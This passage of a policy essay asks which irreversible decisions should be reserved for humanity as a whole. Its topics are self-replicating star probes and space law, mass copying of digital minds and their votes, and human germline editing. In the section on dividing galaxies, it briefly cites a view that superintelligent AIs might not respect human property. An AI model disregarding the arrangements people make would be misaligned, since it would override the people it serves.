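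A century's delay therefore loses about one part in 50 million. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that launching now would make the future worthless, and that a century of thought would remove a hundredth of that risk. The delay would then gain one part in 10,000, or 5,000 times what it loses. In the worked example on option value, waiting another year was justified only if it had a 1.25 percent chance of producing a decisive answer. At Ord's rate, a chance of one in four billion would be enough.

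This calculation omits a larger risk of waiting, that a disaster might strike humanity in the meantime. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate of the risk that an asteroid causes human extinction as about one in 100 million per year. Over a century that is one in a million, or fifty times the loss from receding galaxies, and the risks from human technology are probably much larger. If an early launch would protect humanity from such disasters, the case for it is much stronger than the loss of galaxies alone would make it. But settlements on Mars or among the asteroids would give much of the same protection against an asteroid, and a rule against replicating star probes would still allow them.

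Waiting also harms some people more than others. Someone who wants to leave in person loses the whole opportunity if the wait lasts a century, and no number of galaxies saved for later generations makes up for that.

### What the law requires now

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty declares the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind". Phenomenal World's *Orbital Enclosure* (2026) notes that international law has long regarded orbits and celestial bodies as serving collective and future interests. The treaty bars states from claiming territory in space and makes each state responsible for its companies' activities there, which it must authorise and continually supervise. If a state has reason to think a launch could interfere harmfully with other countries' activities, it must consult those countries first.

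Current space law doesn't let humanity as a whole decide whether to launch a self-replicating probe. Under the Outer Space Treaty, a company needs permission from one government, and other governments can object but can't veto the launch. The treaty makes states liable for damage to other countries, but nobody owns an empty star system, so stripping one for materials would probably not count as damage.

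The Outer Space Treaty has no rule on craft that copy themselves. It also doesn't mention private ownership, a gap that California Globe discusses in an article on private spaceflight. The 1979 Moon Agreement goes further and calls space resources the "common heritage of mankind", but no major launching power has ratified it. Any country can leave the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice. Existing law therefore states the principle behind reserving a decision for humanity as a whole, but provides no way to make such a decision.

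### Dividing space among everyone

Governments could instead agree on who gets what before anyone launches. The AI Futures Project sketches such a division in the epilogue and a supplement to its AI 2040 scenario, in which superintelligent AIs work with human governments after 2040 to plan humanity's future in space. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the plan includes the type of auction used to decide who gets how many galaxies. The project left this out of the main text because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find it too strange.

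People in the scenario receive claims to space resources and can sell them. The supplement also considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, and dividing the resources in stages, with a tenth released at once, a tenth after a century and a tenth after a millennium.

If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, an equal split would give each of the 8 billion people alive today two and a half. But suppose the galaxies were sold instead, and buyers valued them all together at about $500 trillion, roughly the value of everything people own today. Each galaxy would cost $25,000, and a billionaire could buy 40,000.

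Critics object that this would permanently preserve the wealth inequality that existed when superintelligence arrived. Supporters answer that even the poorest would be rich by today's standards. The critics reply that energy may ultimately determine how long a mind can live, so someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. They compare the plan to Russia's privatisation after the Soviet Union fell, when ordinary people sold their vouchers cheaply and a few buyers ended up in control. Anyone who expected the division to be final would also have a reason to get rich beforehand by any means, including opposing safety measures that might slow them down.

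One proposed remedy is to ban people from selling their shares, but this would also prevent trades that both sides want. Releasing space in stages seems better, because people could correct an unfair first round before the second. Even then, a person who could make copies of themselves might collect many shares in later rounds.

*on owning galaxies* doubts that any such claims would last. It argues that superintelligent AIs would have no obvious reason to respect human property, and that even an AI that cared about humanity's interests might not preserve the existing distribution of wealth. If so, a division agreed on paper would settle little. Otherwise, a final division would be about as irreversible as a launch and should face the same test.

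### Which launches the arguments cover

The case for reserving the decision is strongest for any craft, or group of craft, that can settle beyond the solar system and send out more craft without further permission. This includes a 30-gram replicator, a crewed ship with a factory, and a single probe that its owners could later instruct to copy itself. It applies equally to governments and companies. A limit on the number of copies would justify an exception only if outsiders could check that it would hold.

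The rule doesn't cover instrument probes that can't build anything, or settlements in the solar system that people can still reach and inspect. Self-replicating factories in the solar system are a harder case, because using them to take Mercury apart would be irreversible and could give one owner control of much of the Sun's power. But most of the planet would still be there 27 years into the 31-year process, so governments would have time to agree on limits if they started early. Refugees should have a way to leave, provided their settlement doesn't launch replicating probes of its own.

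For star probes, a delay of a century or more is easy to defend on these figures, provided that people use the time to learn and don't neglect the dangers at home. The arguments don't support a permanent ban, since none of them shows that every launch would be bad. They favour making the rule soon, because twenty companies could probably agree on one, but if replicators ever shrink to 30 grams, it would have to bind almost everyone.

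## Creating vast numbers of digital minds

Digital minds could multiply much faster than self-replicating probes, because a digital mind needs only an available computer to copy itself, while a probe must first reach an asteroid and mine it. If one digital mind and all its copies each made a copy every day, there would be about 8.6 billion of them after 33 days, more than the number of humans alive.

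Hardware would slow this down. At one kilowatt each, 8.6 billion minds would use about two and a half times as much electricity as the world generates. At 20 watts each, roughly what a human brain uses, they would use about 5 percent of what the world generates. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect manufacturers to build more hardware as long as the minds on it earn enough to cover the cost.

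Shiller (2026) suggests in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though his plausible range spans several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with outward traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, whether or not they feel anything. In his middle scenario, most of them are virtual friends, personal secretaries and game characters.

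Forecasts of when computers will have experiences vary with who is asked. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, whose median estimates of the chance that such a computer will exist were 20 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050. If the first one arrived by 2040, the median respondent expected all digital minds together to have as much capacity for welfare as a billion humans within five years. The sample probably overrepresents people who take the idea seriously. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026) summarises a larger survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the American public, whose median estimates were 25 to 30 percent by 2034. People who attend consciousness conferences seem more doubtful. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) reports a survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers that asked 247 of them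 which groups contain some conscious members. Six percent chose current AI systems and 39 percent chose future ones. The survey had no "don't know" option, so some of the rest may have been unsure.

### What changes when there are billions

Creating digital minds in large numbers most directly increases the harm that one mistake could do. About 108 billion humans have ever lived. If they lived 30 years on average, they experienced a little over three trillion years of life in total. A billion digital minds running at a thousand times human speed would experience as much in just over three years. If their lives were miserable, their suffering could exceed all the suffering in human history before a government finished investigating.

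A digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster needs roughly a thousand times the hardware. The total amount of experience therefore depends more on computing power than on the number of minds, and a law that capped only the number would still allow a few very fast minds to have as much experience as many slower ones.

Large numbers also make the act hard to undo. A company that regretted creating a million minds could delete them, but if they wanted to go on living, this would be mass killing. It could instead save each mind and switch it off. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) suggests preserving early AI systems in this way so that people can compensate them later. Storage may not be a great obstacle, because copies of one mind share most of their data. If each copy's own memories took up a gigabyte, those of 8.6 billion copies would fill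 8.6 billion gigabytes, a small part of the world's storage. But somebody would have to switch the minds on again, and if nobody ever did, saving them would be little different from deleting them.

How long the copies have lived apart also matters. Forethought asks what would count as death for a being that can branch into several copies and return to an earlier saved state. Ending one of two identical copies a second after they split seems to lose almost nothing, but ending one after thirty years of separate friendships and work would mean losing a person. Mass copying is therefore easiest to reverse in the first days and gets steadily harder.

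Voting shows the problem most clearly. In an election with 100 million voters, a side that loses by 51 to 49 needs over two million more votes. One supporter who could copy themselves daily, with copies that did the same, would have enough votes in 21 days. Welfare payments have a similar problem. If a fund of $10 trillion a year paid everyone on Earth equally, each person would get about $1,250. If 80 billion digital minds joined, each recipient would get about $114, which might be plenty for a digital mind but would not keep a human alive.

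None of these examples requires a mind that matters more than a person. Shulman and Bostrom also discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being than a human from the same resources. Such a being might, for instance, feel pleasure more intensely than any brain can. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* criticizes their paper for not separating one mind that outweighs a human from many minds that do so by number. The distinction matters for policy because a limit on copying would stop many ordinary minds from outvoting humanity but would do nothing about a single being with an enormous claim on everyone's resources.

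### Metzinger's moratorium

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in *Artificial Suffering* (2021), calls for a global ban until 2050 on all research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. He argues that conscious machines might dramatically and irrevocably increase suffering, and that nobody should risk this without very good reasons. Without a good theory of consciousness, or of suffering that applies to machines as well as animals, nobody can calculate how likely such an increase is, and he considers it unethical to run incalculable risks of this size.

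Metzinger's proposal is better designed than a simple prohibition because it would pair the ban with funding for research into what suffering is. Depending on the results, governments could end the ban before 2050, extend it or replace it with more specific rules. Waiting has value mainly if people learn something in the meantime, and the proposal meets that condition.

He also assumes, more controversially, that preventing suffering matters more than increasing happiness. Someone who weighs the two equally can reply that the possible joy of digital minds is just as incalculable as their pain. Our ignorance is then as much a reason to create them as not to, and the case for a ban has to rest on the value of waiting.

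*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls Metzinger's argument unsound and based on a category error, and says he argues that conscious machines would bring about an explosion of human-like suffering. Metzinger's own claim is more cautious. He says that conscious machines may still not exist many centuries from now, and that if they do, they might suffer in ways no human could imagine. Showing that machines probably won't suffer as humans do would not remove the risk he describes.

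Metzinger himself raises a more practical difficulty. The research needed to understand artificial suffering may be the first to produce it, so a strict ban could block the research that would justify lifting the ban. A good theory of suffering would also help anyone who wanted to cause it. His analysis suggests a partial solution to the first problem. He proposes four conditions that any system must meet to suffer, including being conscious and having a conscious model of itself, so researchers might be free to study systems that lack at least one of them. But this is safe only if the conditions are right, and he admits that the theory behind them doesn't exist yet.

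Caviola and Saad asked respondents to rate a moratorium lasting until 2040 from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The median was 5, and only 8 of 65 thought it would be bad. Respondents had to set aside whether anyone could enforce it, so their ratings reflect support for the aim more than for any actual law. Skeptics pointed out that computers would keep improving during the ban. Forethought estimates that, on recent trends, the number of AI systems of a given ability that the world can run could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a mind that appeared after a two-year pause could have 625 times as many copies on its first day as it would have had before the pause. Ending the pause suddenly would therefore make the most dangerous step larger, but ending it gradually, with small numbers at first, would avoid most of that increase.

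### Limits on copying and on votes

Shulman and Bostrom would let digital minds exist but change the rules about reproduction and voting. They ask what humans would do if anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a machine. Governments would probably restrict the machine's use, since otherwise a few irresponsible people could bankrupt any welfare system. They might require a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits. If such limits would be fair to humans, they are probably fair to digital minds that can reproduce as quickly.

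A bond would ensure that someone has provided for each new mind, but a rich company could still afford to create billions. Permits would limit the total, but someone would have to decide how many to issue and who gets them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that someone who copies themselves might have to share their own vote with the copies, so that even two million copies would have only one vote between them. This works well when a mind chooses to copy itself, but badly when a company does the copying, because a company has no vote to share. If the copies had to divide the original mind's vote instead, an opponent could leave that mind with almost no vote by copying it against its will. The rule also becomes less fair over time, as copies that once thought alike become different people with a tiny fraction of a vote each.

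In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production. They add that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies, to remove the incentive to make them. That would punish the copies for their maker's crime, much as laws once denied inheritance to children born outside marriage. Limits on production seem better, because they apply before there are any copies to treat unfairly.

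Limits on copying digital minds can't work in one country alone. A government that allowed unlimited copying would attract the companies that wanted it, and its economy could soon outgrow those of its more careful neighbours. Enforcing the limits would also mean inspecting private computers, which Bostrom and Shulman accept.

### The case for creating them

On many moral views, creating a good life is itself good, and a world with trillions of happy digital minds would be far better than one with a few billion humans. Shulman and Bostrom note that on such views, failing to create these minds would be an existential catastrophe comparable to human extinction. Someone who holds such a view might think that no one has the right to forbid the creation of digital minds, just as no government may forbid parents to have a happy child.

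One common reply is the philosopher Jan Narveson's slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people", which implies that nobody has a duty to create anyone. Shulman and Bostrom object that the strict version of this view would also remove any reason to protect future generations from climate change, and most people reject it for that reason. Another common reply, from the philosopher Nicholas Agar, is that humans have a reason not to create beings with much stronger claims than their own, because they might then owe those beings nearly everything.

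Agar's reply assumes that the two sides must compete for the same resources. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving all of them to super-beneficiaries, and giving 99.99 percent to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 percent to humans. Someone who wants to maximize total welfare loses almost nothing by accepting the third option. If about 20 billion galaxies are within reach, humans would still get two million, or one for every 4,000 people alive today. Shulman and Bostrom think this may be at least 90 percent as good for ordinary humans as having everything.

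The arithmetic is persuasive, but the agreement has to last after digital minds vastly outnumber humans. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. They acknowledge that engineering someone's wishes to secure their consent may be wrong, and they write in a later paper that engineered consent does not reliably protect an AI's interests. A company that mass-produced minds on its own would choose the majority that humanity then had to live with, and no company could make the agreement on humanity's behalf.

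The argument from happy minds is also a weak objection to a temporary ban. At Ord's rate, waiting until 2050 would lose about one part in 200 million of the reachable universe. A 1 percent chance that the ban became permanent would mean an expected loss about two million times as large. People who want a universe full of happy minds should therefore care much more about whether a ban is certain to end than about how long it lasts.

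### No test for a mind

All of these proposals need a way to tell which systems have interests, and scientists have no accepted one. In *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, many of whom work at Google DeepMind, built a model that combines competing theories of consciousness. Some of these theories focus on the computations a system performs, and others on its physical structure or whether it has a living body. The model put the probability that current language models are conscious anywhere from below 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on which theories one trusts and how one reads the evidence. The researchers warn that this range shows how sensitive the answer is to assumptions and isn't an empirical estimate.

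A ban on any system with at least a 1 percent chance of being conscious might close much of today's AI industry, while a ban with a 90 percent threshold might never apply. Choosing a threshold will probably get harder, because Chandaria and colleagues find that the signs of consciousness in many theories overlap closely with the features that general intelligence needs. Some of Caviola and Saad's respondents thought people would lose little from a moratorium, since they could still benefit from AI that isn't conscious. If the overlap is real, it may be hard to build advanced AI without making it possibly conscious, and a ban on possible minds could amount to a ban on advanced AI.

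The uncertainty also brings back the unilateralist's curse. If twenty developers agreed to stop when they thought their systems might be conscious, the one most doubtful about machine consciousness would carry on. Metzinger's word "knowingly" adds to the problem, because a developer could avoid investigating and then say it knew of no risk.

Asking AI systems whether they have feelings doesn't settle the question. Forethought notes that customers want companions that seem to have feelings, while owners have reason to train their systems to deny having them and to say they prefer to serve. Outward traits are easier to observe, but a company can change them too. Shiller scores five traits from 1 to 3 and treats a system with a total of 10 as about twice as "minded" as one with 7. He designed the scale for forecasting. If a regulator used it, a company could cut its system's total from 10 to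 8 by giving it less personality. That would lower its rating by more than a third without changing anything the system might feel.

Even with a perfect test for consciousness, we would still need to decide how to count digital minds. Chandaria and colleagues describe the philosopher David Chalmers's distinction between several things a user might be talking to, such as the model, the copy on a particular set of machines, or the thread of a single conversation. A popular chatbot is one mind if we count models, but it may be hundreds of millions if we count conversations. Caviola and Saad considered specifying how their respondents should count minds but couldn't find a suitable way.

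People could also wrongly give moral standing to systems that feel nothing. They might then divert resources from humans and animals that do feel, or forbid the monitoring and deceptive tests that help keep AI safe. These risks are a good reason to avoid granting extensive rights on weak evidence. They are a much weaker objection to limiting the number of digital minds, since having fewer copies can't wrong a system that feels nothing, though its users may lose out.

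### Which step to reserve

Creating the first digital mind, copying such minds in vast numbers and granting them rights give different results on the four tests for a reserved decision. Different rights also have to be assessed separately, because protecting digital minds from cruelty would have very different effects from giving them the vote.

| Step | Can anyone undo it? | Does it spread by itself? | Does it close a choice for others? | Could a smaller group contain it? | Grade |
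|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating one digital mind | Partly. Its makers can save it and switch it off, but can't undo what it felt | Only if it can copy itself | For that mind, but not for strangers | Yes | Leave to countries |
| Copying minds into the billions | Less and less, as the copies live separate lives | Yes, if the copies earn enough to pay for more | Yes, through their claims on resources and power | No. Software crosses borders | Reserve for humanity |
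| Protecting minds from cruelty | Yes, by repealing the law | No | Very little | Yes | Leave to countries |
| Giving every copy a vote | Not by voting, once the copies are a majority | No, but copying multiplies the votes | Yes | Only while the numbers are small | Reserve if copying is unlimited |

Metzinger would object to the first row, since one mind could suffer terribly. That is a strong reason for countries to regulate or forbid the research. But the harm falls on that mind, as the harm from editing one embryo falls on the person born from it, and a national government can deal with it. His argument about an explosion of suffering is about how many minds are created.

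The first digital mind may be created along with many others. Caviola and Saad's respondents thought the first digital minds would probably come from machine learning, with companies in the lead, and many doubted that anyone would create them deliberately. Companies already run a single AI model for millions of users at once. If the first conscious system were a commercial model, its makers could take the first two steps on the day of its release without noticing either. A rule that took effect only once someone announced the first mind would then come too late.

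Recent laws mostly address rights. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 barred legal personhood for AI. Either state could repeal its law, and neither law limits how many possible minds a company may create. Public opinion may also shift. Caviola and Saad's survey respondents expected that, ten years after the first digital mind, about half of citizens would support basic protection from harm and about 30 percent would support civil rights such as self-ownership. When the survey appeared, Caviola and Saad knew of no government with a plan for digital minds, and of only one leading AI company, Anthropic, that had publicly acknowledged that digital minds might arise on the current path. Anthropic had started a research programme on the welfare of its models and begun to publish assessments.

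Some precautions make sense whether or not AI systems are conscious, much like the safe minimum standard in conservation. Developers can keep saved states of their systems, avoid training methods that might resemble pain when others work as well, and increase numbers in stages. These steps burden developers far less than a ban would, and they preserve the chance to make amends. They don't stop a company from creating a population that outnumbers humanity, so systems that might plausibly be minds still need a limit on scale. Deciding how plausible is enough partly means weighing possible suffering against the loss of useful AI. If decisions about mass copying are reserved for humanity, the companies that profit from it shouldn't set that threshold, and whoever does will have to decide whether existing digital minds get a say.

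## Altering human nature

People have already tried to reserve in law the irreversible decision to alter the inherited nature of the human species. In *Protecting the Endangered Human*, the American legal scholars Annas, Andrews and Isasi (2002) argued that no scientist or company has the moral warrant to redesign humans, and their draft treaty applies the same principle to nations. They wanted the decision made "democratically, by a body that is representative of everyone on the planet". In a footnote, they name the United Nations as the only current candidate.

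They reasoned that people have equal rights because they all belong to one species, so a new kind of human could unsettle the basis of everyone's rights. They also wanted to reverse the burden of proof by requiring anyone who wished to alter the species to get permission first. They thought only an international ban could do this, because scientists and laboratories can move between countries.

The proposed Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species, which never became a treaty, would have required member countries to ban starting a pregnancy with a cloned embryo or with embryos, eggs or sperm that carry a deliberate inheritable change. Members could not have exempted themselves from any clause.

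The argument for the draft concerns changes to a fundamental characteristic of humanity, but the ban would also cover correcting a single letter of DNA that causes a fatal disease. The argument also requires a body that represents everyone, but the draft creates only a conference of member countries to oversee the ban. The draft has no procedure by which humanity could grant permission. Annas and colleagues accept that cloning might be justified if a catastrophe left everyone sterile, but it is unclear who could allow it under their draft.

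### What international law already forbids

UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) calls the human genome the heritage of humanity, but only "in a symbolic sense". Without that qualification, a shared heritage might suggest shared control, and few people would want foreign governments to vote on decisions about their children. UNESCO's member states adopted the declaration unanimously, and the UN General Assembly later adopted it too. It is not binding, though UNESCO describes it as a moral commitment by states.

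The Oviedo Convention, a treaty on medicine and human rights, binds the states that have ratified it. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the European Union, opened the treaty for signature in 1997, and it came into force in 1999. Article 13 allows changes to a person's genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genome of any descendants. Because the rule depends on the aim, a cancer treatment that happens to damage a patient's sperm does not break it.

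According to the treaty's explanatory notes, misuse of the technology "may endanger not only the individual but the species itself". *Germline engineering and human rights* notes that the ban makes no exception, even for parents who want to spare a child a lethal condition. Germany and the United Kingdom have not joined the treaty, but both forbid germline editing in their own law, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*.

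Between 2020 and 2022 the treaty's bioethics committee reconsidered Article 13. The Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022) reports that the committee found the conditions for changing the rule were not met. The committee clarified that laboratories may edit embryos for research with ethical approval, as long as nobody uses those embryos to have a child.

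### The He Jiankui case and the calls for a moratorium

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited with CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. He had recruited seven couples in which the father had HIV, and he hoped to make their children resistant to the virus. China had guidelines against this, but they were not legally binding. He received a three-year jail sentence in 2019 (Hunt, 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*). China later amended its criminal code to ban implanting edited embryos (BioEdge, *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome*).

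He Jiankui's experiment resembles the unilateralist's curse, because he went ahead when nearly all his colleagues thought it far too early. But at least half a dozen scientists knew of his plans and kept quiet at his request, according to *New call to ban gene-edited babies divides biologists* (Cohen, 2019). Any of them could have raised the alarm, so more reporting might have done as much good as more humility.

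Four months after the announcement, 18 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called in the journal *Nature* for a worldwide moratorium. One of them was Eric Lander, then president of the Broad Institute, a genetics research centre in Massachusetts. They proposed that governments pledge not to allow the birth of gene-edited children for a fixed period, perhaps five years. A nation that then wanted to permit a particular edit would give public notice, take part in an open international assessment and make sure its own people broadly supported the plan.

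After that, the nation would decide for itself. "Nations might well choose different paths," the group wrote, although it also described editing as an issue that will ultimately affect the entire species. Lander's group would require each nation to listen to the rest of humanity, while Annas and colleagues would require humanity to agree. The unilateralist's curse could therefore recur among nations, and the international assessment would reduce it only to the extent that shared evidence brought their judgments closer.

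The call divided biologists. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate who had helped organise two international summits on gene editing, agreed that editing was not yet safe but saw no need for a moratorium. He had earlier called such a ban "draconian". Helen O'Neill, a geneticist at University College London, said that the many national prohibitions already amounted to a global ban. Lander agreed that something like a moratorium existed, and said he wanted nations to discuss what came next. He admitted that nobody could force a country to keep a voluntary pledge, and his proposal relied on international disapproval instead.

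Governments never jointly made the pledge. In 2021 the World Health Organization published a framework for governing genome editing and recommended a review after three years. *Navigating the human gene editing scene and proposing a new governance framework* found that no such review had appeared by the end of 2025.

In May 2025 the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and two other organisations called for a ten-year moratorium on editing the human germline. They argued that there is not enough evidence that editing is safe, that few cases need it while other therapies improve, and that there is no worldwide ethical consensus (ISCT, 2025). The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). The three organisations represent people who develop gene therapies that do not pass to children, so they have expertise, but also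 an interest in avoiding a scandal that would frighten patients and investors.

In 2002, Annas and colleagues asked what the world had learned in the five years since an American commission proposed a pause on human cloning. The same question is useful for embryo editing. Since 2019, researchers have learned a good deal about how to edit DNA precisely. The original CRISPR method breaks both strands of DNA, which in embryos can cause large unintended changes or even the loss of a whole chromosome. A newer method, base editing, changes a single letter, and in 2026 two research teams used it in early human embryos. Amander Clark, a reproductive scientist in Los Angeles who took no part in the work, told Hunt that six years earlier she had considered editing embryos a "non-starter". Scientists still warn of significant obstacles. Governments have made far less progress on who should decide, and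 another ten years would do little to keep options open without work on that question.

### Companies and new laws

Several American companies now want to make embryo editing a medical service. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* names Bootstrap Bio, Preventive and Manhattan Genomics. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes how the startup's scientists test which editing tools can correct disease mutations in stem cells taken from donated embryos.

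American law forbids using an edited embryo to make a baby, and Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering such experiments. Tie hopes her company's data will persuade Congress to lift that restriction. In November 2025, the three organisations behind the ten-year moratorium restated their position in response to such commercial efforts.

Critics doubt that the companies will stop at disease. Tie told NPR that she only wants to help people have healthy children, but Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, thinks companies in the field are really in the business of improving babies. Some supporters openly want this. In June 2025 about 100 people met in Berkeley to discuss the future of reproduction, including ways to engineer smarter and stronger children. The physicist Stephen Hsu predicted there that historians would mark the meeting as the moment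 when "humans seized control of their own evolution as a species".

Japan has moved the other way. Its guidelines already prohibited transferring an edited embryo to the womb, but breaking them carried no penalty, according to JST (2025), Japan's science and technology agency. Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that in July 2026 parliament made such transfers a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. Basic research remains legal, though researchers must submit a plan to the government and wait 60 days before starting.

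| Rule or proposal | Whom it binds | What it would stop | Who could later allow edited births |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO declaration, 1997 | Nobody, legally | Nothing by force of law | No procedure |
| Oviedo Convention, Article 13 | States that have ratified it | Any edit meant to change descendants | Those states, by changing the treaty |
| Draft treaty by Annas and colleagues, 2002 | Nobody, as no country adopted it | Cloned and edited pregnancies | In principle a body for all humanity, but the draft creates none |
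| Moratorium call by Lander's group, 2019 | Nobody, as it relied on a voluntary pledge | Edited births for about five years | Each nation, after consulting others |
| Moratorium call by ISCT and others, 2025 | Nobody | Edited births for ten years | Not settled |
| Japan's law, 2026 | People in Japan | Implanting edited embryos | Japan's parliament |

### Would a thousand edited children change the species?

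About 130 million children are born each year. If clinics edited a thousand of them, those children would make up less than 0.001 percent of births. An edit that neither helps nor hinders its carriers stays about that rare in later generations. If clinics kept editing a thousand embryos a year for ten generations, about 11,000 carriers would be born each year by the end, or less than 0.01 percent of births.

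A genetic edit that helped its carriers have more children would spread slowly. With a 5 percent advantage, an edit that began in a thousand babies would take around 250 generations, or 7,000 years, to make up half of all copies of the gene. That would give people ample time to notice the change and respond. A gene drive would need only about 18 generations.

Most medical edits would introduce nothing new, because correcting a disease mutation usually means restoring the version of the gene that most people already have. The main danger is a mistake, such as an unintended mutation, which could harm the child and some of the child's descendants. That risk is serious enough for countries to forbid the procedure today, but it doesn't give all of humanity a claim to decide.

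Human nature also changes without anyone's decision. The UNESCO declaration describes a genome that "by its nature evolves". Each baby has roughly 60 or 70 mutations that neither parent had, or more than eight billion a year across all births. Some human customs have also redirected evolution. After people began to keep cattle, the ability to digest milk in adulthood spread through several populations, though no herder intended it.

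The human genome already changes through natural mutation, which weakens any argument that people must pass it on intact. This does not show that deliberate changes are harmless, just as the fact that everyone dies does not excuse killing. Natural mutations have no common direction, but a popular edit could make the same change in millions of children within a generation. The case for reserving the decision for humanity as a whole therefore has to rest on how many people such changes affect and who controls their direction.

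### The parents' freedom and the child's claim

Some couples have a strong reason to want editing. NPR interviewed Nicole and Asaf Ezra, who have invested in Origin Genomics and given it three embryos. Nicole has an inherited condition that fills the digestive system with growths that can become cancerous, and surgeons removed most of her large intestine when she was 13. They have used IVF to look for embryos without the mutation, and lost the pregnancy that came from the one healthy embryo they found.

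Each of their embryos has a 50 percent chance of not inheriting the mutation. If they can produce five embryos, the chance that all of them carry it is only about 3 percent, so selection would usually be enough. A few couples have no unaffected embryos to select. If both parents have cystic fibrosis, every embryo will normally inherit it, and editing might be the only way to have a healthy child related to them both.

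The legal scholar John Robertson and the philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended a wide freedom to reproduce. Robertson argued that the law should protect even cloning, at least when it is the only way for someone to have a genetically related child. Annas and colleagues reply that a genetic tie cannot be all that matters. If a man's identical twin had a child with the man's wife, the genetic tie would be the same, but hardly anyone would think this satisfied the man's right to have a child.

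The reply is effective against a right to a genetic copy of oneself, but weaker against the claim of the couple with cystic fibrosis, who want to have a child together without the disease. A worldwide ban would require them to give up something very important to them to prevent an effect on the species too small to measure. That is a good reason to leave medical editing to national law.

In *The Future of Human Nature*, the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objects to genetic design on the child's behalf. Teenagers can argue with their upbringing and reject their parents' plans, but they cannot argue with a decision their parents made about their genes. Habermas fears that people designed to someone else's wishes would not see their lives as their own, or see themselves as the equals of those who designed them. He makes an exception for preventing severe disease, because parents can reasonably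 assume that the child would have agreed.

Nobody chooses their own genes, but Habermas argues that it matters whether they were set by another person or by chance. How much it matters depends on the edit. A child edited to be tall can still refuse to play basketball, and correcting Nicole Ezra's mutation would impose no plan on a child's life. Editing a child to be obedient, however, might remove the child's ability to object.

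Hans Jonas, another German philosopher, made a related argument against cloning, which Annas and colleagues adopt. He argued that a clone would know too much about how an earlier person with the same genes had turned out, and so lose the freedom that comes from not knowing. An edited child is not a copy of an earlier person, so this argument doesn't apply to editing.

Even at its strongest, the child's claim is against its own parents, and a national court or parliament can protect it. Habermas's worry about equality extends beyond the family, but it would concern people everywhere only if designed children became common.

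### Mass adoption and competition

Competition could make editing common even if most parents would rather do without it. In the Adam Smith Institute's *The implications of designer babies*, Madsen Pirie describes height and looks as positional goods, which are worth having only if others have less of them. Suppose parents value the advantage their child would get from a height edit at 10, and count its medical risks as a loss of 4. A couple gains 6 if nobody else edits, but if everyone does, the advantage disappears and each child is left with the risks.

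Pirie doesn't think this justifies a ban. He thinks health and intelligence are different because a healthier or cleverer population benefits everyone, including people with unedited genes. He expects the rich to use editing first and prices then to fall, and argues that a British ban would limit the benefits to people who can fly to Singapore. Alta Charo, an American law professor, also expects people to travel for editing, but she fears that they will end up in unregulated clinics. Both predictions suggest that people will avoid one country's rules by going to another, which is a reason for countries to coordinate, whether they want a ban or safe access.

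Mass adoption of embryo editing would result from many couples' choices, so it resembles climate change more than a probe launch, which one actor could carry out alone. It calls for shared limits on the edits that clinics may sell, such as a ban on edits for height. Embryo editing requires IVF, which accounts for less than 1 percent of births worldwide, so governments would probably have years of warning before mass adoption.

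A country with 10 million births a year that edited half of them would alter about 4 percent of the world's newborns by its own decision. Its rivals might feel they had to follow, particularly if the edits promised more capable workers or soldiers. The biophysicist Gregory Stock thought a treaty restricting such edits would fail because each nation could profit by breaking it and capturing the market. If he is right, a national programme could set off a worldwide change that no other country had wanted. That makes it a good candidate for a reserved decision, unlike the work of a single clinic.

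### Changes to motives

The strongest candidate for a decision reserved for humanity as a whole is a large programme to change what people want or how they judge right and wrong. Most genetic edits to physical traits could in principle be reversed, since the same technology could restore the old sequence in later embryos, but somebody would have to want to restore it. If a government made a generation more obedient, or less troubled by cruelty, the people able to reverse the change would be the least inclined to do so.

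Such edits are far off. Complex traits depend on thousands of genes with tiny effects, so Pirie expects parents to start by choosing among embryos instead of editing them. Companies already sell tests that rank embryos for traits such as IQ and height. A rule limited to editing would not apply to a government that changed its population's character by selecting embryos, so the reserved decision should be defined by its effect and scale.

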